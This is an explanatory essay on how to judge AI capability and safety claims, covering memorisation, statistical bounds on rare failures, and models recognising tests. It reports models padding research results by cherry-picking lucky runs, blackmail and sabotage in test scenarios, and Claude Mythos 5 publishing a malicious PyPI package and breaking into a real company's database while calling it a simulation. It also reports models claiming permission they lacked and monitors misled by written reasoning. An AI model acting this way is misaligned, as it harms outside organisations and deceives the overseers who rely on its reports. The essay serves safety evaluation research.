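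Pleiss and colleagues also argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each 1,000 tokens cut the loss by 22.5 per cent on openings but by only 3.8 per cent on random placements. But GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each random placement, five times as many as on an opening, so even perfect play would have cut the loss by only 5.9 per cent per 1,000 tokens. This measure therefore cannot distinguish poor generalisation from a problem that takes longer to work through.

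The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026 and ran with extended reasoning switched off. The figures are weak evidence about current models, but anyone can test those models on the same three sets of positions. A new test could usefully add rare positions that match the openings in material and number of legal moves, as Pleiss and colleagues suggest.

### Learning the rules of new games

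Progress on unfamiliar tasks can be very fast. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. When it appeared in March 2026, leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent.

ARC Prize tests models on two set-ups, and scores can differ greatly between them. On the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other is adapted to the developer's own models. For OpenAI's, it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by enabling the same two features.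 Much of the models' apparent inability to learn the games was due to losing memory between turns.

The standard figure is useful for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all through the same plain interface. The adapted figure is a better guide to what a customer can get from the model. Neither measures rule-learning alone, since the standard figure also depends on how well a model takes notes.

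On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, which helps to rule out blind trial and error. It kept notes in a compact shorthand on object positions, the rules it had inferred and its plans. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what happened next. These are signs that it had built a working model of the games' dynamics.

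Even a perfect score covers a limited range of situations. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not regard success on them as proof of general intelligence. Some games are also public, and a developer could train a model on many games in the same style. The hidden games would then be new to the model but similar to those it trained on.

### Predicting an experiment that the model may not run

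A tester can check the claim that a model can simulate a physical system by asking the model to predict the result of an experiment that is not in the record. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes such a test. An agent gets a sample of an unknown material, one heating experiment and a program that simulates how heat flows through the sample. It may design four more experiments, and must then estimate the material's properties, with margins of error, and predict a measurement that it cannot make.

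The simulator may be wrong in ways the agent has to discover. For example, the real sample may contain a glued joint or lose heat through its sides. An agent that just adjusts the simulator until it fits the first experiment may mispredict the final measurement. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Some other Claude models were reliable only at their highest reasoning settings.

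The task tests whether an agent can find and repair a faulty simulation by intervening on the system. Success doesn't show that the agent could predict heat flow without the simulator, or that it could do the same for an economy, where nobody can run four experiments on demand.

### Matching a method the model has not seen

Testing a claim that AI can do original research requires a problem whose answer the model has not read. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe such a test from Epoch AI. The answer was a training method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). It lets a model learn from written feedback on its failed attempts, such as error messages, instead of from a score alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the self-distillation paper, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a method that beat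 a strong existing one.

Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older methods it knew. A more generous assessment puts the figure at 35 per cent, but Sol's method also slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones, and Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Anyone who relied on the write-ups would have overestimated the models.

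Such a test soon becomes unreliable for newer models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably trained on text that included the paper, and both showed signs of having memorised it. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it. Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memorisation.

In these later runs, neither of the newer models matched the published result, and nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The low scores in the first runs therefore reflect difficulty in carrying out an idea as well as in having one. A fairer measure of invention would compare each model's gain with its gain when given the paper. The test also covers only one method, so it cannot show how often a model would find a good idea elsewhere in the field.

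AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with no published answers. Agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both were rejected. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, but gave up their more ambitious ideas early and stopped with over half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging and may have preferred their own approach. A test scored by a numerical metric avoids this bias.

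This is consistent with the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. They succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, which requires no new idea. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports an estimate by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risks, that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI. A company can gain that much speed from better engineering even if its models rarely invent a method.

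### Proofs of open problems

The answer to an open problem cannot have been in the training data, because nobody knew it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. Rodriguez mentions another, which had gone unsolved for 87 years before AI helped to settle it. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also credits that later model with helping to solve long-standing problems. These successes show that large models can contribute to new results.

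A model that solves a long-standing open problem in mathematics can still draw on memory. Mathematicians often publish partial results and techniques for decades before anyone solves such a problem, and a model that recalls them all has an advantage that no person has. But a lookup table of that literature would not contain the missing steps. The model also had to select the right results, adapt them and supply those steps, and a checked proof shows that the combination works.

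Announced successes do not show how often a model succeeds. Suppose a company tries a model on 200 open problems and announces only the 10 it solves. The success rate is 5 per cent, but readers who see only the announcements cannot distinguish this from 10 successes in 10 attempts. Readers could estimate the rate only if the company listed the problems in advance and published every outcome. Even then, the rate would apply only to problems chosen in the same way, since the company may have picked those that looked easiest to solve.

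It is also hard to tell how much of the work the model did. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve open problems could mean that the model did anything from checking a step to finding most of a proof. A full record of its exchanges with mathematicians would show which ideas came from the model. Testers could also give the same problem to the model alone, and to other mathematicians with the model's help. If only one expert can get a proof out of it, the result is evidence of that expert's skill as much as the model's.

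Mathematics is an unusually favourable field because a program can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and easily discard the failures. But in much of science, checking an idea takes months of laboratory work, and in open-ended research it may not be clear what would count as success. The agents whose papers the reviewers rejected had trouble with that kind of judgement. A run of proofs is therefore good evidence about other problems with quick and reliable checks, but much weaker evidence about fields without them.

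### Dangerous abilities and memorised knowledge

Evidence of memorisation normally lowers an estimate of what a model can do on new tasks, but it should not lower an estimate of how much harm someone could do with the model. For example, a model might be able to break into a server only by repeating a published attack on a known weakness. If the owner hasn't repaired the weakness, that attack works just as well as a new one would.

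The formula for contaminated scores makes the difference explicit. Let f now be the share of an attacker's tasks for which the model remembers a solution. Suppose f is 0.3, and the model succeeds on 90 per cent of those tasks but on only 5 per cent of the rest. Someone interested in its ability to solve new problems should look at the 5 per cent. Someone worried about misuse should start from

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

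or about 30 per cent. Even this may be too low, because an attacker can choose the targets. One who sticks to tasks with known solutions will succeed 90 per cent of the time.

If a model has memorised the letters of the right answers to a multiple-choice test on dangerous biology, its score is no evidence that it could guide anyone through an experiment. The score doesn't show that the model is harmless either, so the tester should replace the questions. Recalled material may add little to the danger if anyone can find it with a search engine. Testers can measure how much the model adds by comparing what people achieve with it to what they achieve with ordinary sources alone. The comparison is the same whether the model worked the material out or remembered it.

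A model can therefore be poor at inventing methods and still need strong safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none of them reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Sol's 15 per cent on Epoch AI's test is relevant to the self-improvement rating but does not justify relaxing the other two.

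The set-up matters more when testing for misuse. A tester who wants to compare models fairly may prefer the plain interface of the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up. An attacker will use whatever works best, so a test for dangerous abilities that leaves out memory between steps, or the ability to run code, could miss most of the risk. Epoch AI tests whether models learn from repeated play partly because a model that learns while in use could acquire a dangerous ability after its release, when the tests for that ability are already over.

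## Judging claims that a model is safe

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. No number of good results can prove that a model is safe, because safety means that it will not do certain things, and a single failure would refute that. The failures that matter may be very rare or occur only in conditions that nobody thought to test. A model may also behave better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use.

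### Trials without a failure

Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its uses. If a tester runs n independent trials drawn from the same uses, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. For 3,000 trials, this gives a limit of about 0.1 per cent, while Hoeffding's bound would give a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Showing with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

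A test of 3,000 trials can easily miss serious failures that are rare. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had an 88 per cent chance of including none of these six.

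The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the checks catch only a fraction s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so missing half the failures doubles the bound. Anthropic's first search overlooked some runs with internet access, and a fourth incident later turned up among them.

Repeating a scenario adds less information than the number of trials suggests. Suppose a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends only on the scenario. The 3,000 trials then amount to 30 independent ones. If the model passes them all, its failure rate across all possible scenarios could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's count were attempts at the same exercise, and all four involved attacks on the same company.

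### When use differs from the test

The bound covers only uses that resemble the trials. For each kind of situation x, let t(x) be its share of the trials, u(x) its share of real uses and f(x) the chance of failure in it. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the test, then

failure rate in use = Σ u(x)f(x) ≤ k Σ t(x)f(x) = k × failure rate in the test

Suppose 0.1 per cent of trials give the model an impossible task, but 2 per cent of real tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks are then 20 times as common in use as in the trials. If no other situation is more under-represented, k is 20, and 3,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in use is below about 2 per cent.

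If the test contains no impossible tasks, no value of k works. The model could fail on every impossible task, which would mean 20,000 failures in a million uses, and still have a perfect test record. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

### Training that fits the test

Training can make a model's behaviour look safe on one test without changing it much elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using three fictional scenarios in which a model has a goal and can reach it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several kinds of data and measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over the three scenarios.

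| Further training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two kinds of training look equally good on this test. In a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. The advice data were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it.

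Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test, while Claude Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in other ways.

A model can memorise how to behave on a safety test without storing any particular scenario. It can learn to refuse whenever a story contains a tempting secret and a threat of shutdown, without becoming less willing to cause harm in other settings. The gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found on reasoning benchmarks were shallow in the same sense.

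The quality of the explanations seems to matter more than the subject of the training data. As a last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no further training.

The researchers compared many datasets on the same three scenarios, so the scores may be slightly too high, as with any reused test set. Three scenarios are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of such dilemmas, a perfect record on all three would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

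In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. A model might just learn to recite the constitution, so the researchers compared how well models remembered it with how well they behaved. Models that remembered it better also behaved better, but some models had trained on far more text than others, which could have improved both recall and behaviour.

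Such methods do not always work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment, in which one model was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved ones. Both scored about the same on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is unclear why their results differ.

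Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since they were looking for the methods that generalised best and also found some that did not generalise.

A model may generalise poorly because examples of good behaviour do not specify why the behaviour is good. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning but different earlier documents about how they should behave, and the models could end up with different values. The fine-tuning examples did not determine what the models would do in new situations, much as recordings from one valley of the Duffing oscillator do not determine the motion in the other.

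### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0 per cent in Anthropic's evaluations, but had detected that it was being tested. One conjecture is that earlier training on similar scenarios made the tests easier to recognise, which could explain why the model behaved worse elsewhere.

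Recognition reduces the number of informative trials. Let r be the share of trials that the model takes for ordinary use. If its behaviour in the other trials is no guide to ordinary use, a clean record gives a bound of

3 ÷ (rn)

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests, only the other 300 are informative about ordinary use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises every trial as a test, the results give no bound for ordinary use.

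The tester can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri 2.0, a newer version of the company's auditing tool, which makes test scenarios more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests.

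A more direct check is to change whether the model detects that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. The tester can run the same scenario with and without signs that it is artificial. A tester with access to the model's internal activity can also try to suppress whatever represents "this is a test". If misbehaviour then rises, and random changes of the same size to that activity have no such effect, the model's earlier good behaviour probably depended on detecting the test.

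### The incidents on the real internet

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents, all of which happened during cybersecurity exercises where the model had to find a secret on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

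Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing separate copies of it the result of each action in isolation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent in the original run. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies were asked directly about each result. But the original model had often addressed the question too, and described 72 per cent of the results as part of a simulation. Its long history of earlier actions seems to have changed how it interpreted the same evidence.

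The researchers then returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, edited the evidence and let it continue. When they added signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the intended environment in about 45 per cent of runs, as it had before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

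Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by assuming that the exercise gave it permission to attack a company it described as real. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model continued to access the company's systems (from 69 to 67 per cent of runs). A notice prohibiting access reduced this to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A test that varied only the evidence that the company was real would have missed the effect of prohibiting access.

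When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were part of the exercise, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. Short tests can therefore make an instruction look more reliable than it is in a run of several hours.

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had not included a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such a test, with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

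The improvement is encouraging, but the rates are hard to apply to ordinary use, because the program that runs the test tries to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in practice. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour is still worrying, because Mythos 5 had made the same statement when it was false.

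### Safety that depends on limited ability

A developer can instead argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever it tries to do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training.

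The reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

Arguing that a model is safe because its abilities are limited avoids having to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. But the argument has to be made again for each more capable model, and it can quickly become outdated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk.

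The argument also requires good tests of ability. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do worse than it can. According to Kumari, Anthropic's risk report raises this possibility. As with misuse by people, a harmful ability counts even if the model has only memorised it.

### Evidence from inside the model

Internal evidence is most valuable when a model's behaviour and written reasoning are poor guides to its safety. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, testers will have less text to check, but anyone with access to the model will still be able to examine the internal activity that produces its answers.

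A model's account of its actions can also change with the question. In Anthropic's investigation, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13 per cent of its answers, but in 27 per cent when the question promised that the operators would not read the reply. In 75 per cent of cases, Opus 4.7 at first answered that it had permission. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, the model always conceded that it had none.

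Written reasoning can also mislead a monitoring program. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which described a simulation, but about 50 per cent when it was given only the actions and their results.

Evidence from a model's internal activity has not yet settled such questions. Anthropic used one tool that turns this activity into written explanations, which can be false, and another that measures how closely the activity matches the usual activity before a given word. The second tool gives only scores for single words. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less certain internally than its statements implied. Anthropic's researchers still trust the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because they have more experience interpreting them.

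Tools that examine a model's internals can fail to generalise, just as behavioural tests can. Suppose a tester trains a probe to detect deception using examples in which a model lies about simple facts. The probe may work perfectly on new examples of that kind but miss a model that misjudges evidence in its own favour, because that does not resemble a deliberate lie. If a probe detects no deception, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

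### Rules for audits

Developers should keep some audits out of both training and the choice between versions of a model, since picking the version with the best audit score also reuses a test set. An audit written after training is a useful substitute. When Anthropic trained its recent models, it was not closely tracking the tendency to interpret evidence in a convenient way. It later built 12 scenarios to measure this on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5. These scores are better evidence of generalisation than they would be if they had guided training. They may still somewhat overstate the gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models, because Anthropic chose scenarios that had caused Mythos 5 and other models to reason badly.

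Testers should vary the setting as well as the wording. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the difference with a network that recognises forks. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is only slightly outside the training data, which is about where the post places most safety evaluations. A wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, is much further outside it.

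For an AI agent, the setting includes its tools, the length of the task, whether the task is possible and who has given permission. Even small details can matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so an audit that always called the AI Claude would have underestimated the rate of sabotage.

Passing a safety test means more if the same test can catch a model with a known fault. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's models had made on the AI company Hugging Face. None of eight released Claude models carried out the attack, but a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. The test could therefore detect at least one kind of dangerous model.

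Without such a check, a developer may conclude that two models are equally safe when the audit is too insensitive to detect a difference. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. The second scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. After the incidents, Anthropic concluded that leaving out the exercises had been a mistake.

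A safety report should state which audits the developer withheld from training and model selection, and how many distinct scenarios they contained. It should also give the number of runs and the share in which the model showed signs of recognising a test. If the public version omits evidence, readers need to know whether that evidence affects the conclusion. When METR reviewed the misalignment section, examples missing from the public report led its reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

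Confidence in a safety claim should fall the more the conditions of use differ from those tested. If the tester can estimate how much more common a situation is in use than in the test, they can use the factor k to decide how far to raise the bound. If a situation is missing from the test, the tester should either add it or exclude it from the claim. For example, 3,000 conversations without a failure are very weak evidence that an agent will be safe when it works unattended for 30 hours with access to real accounts.
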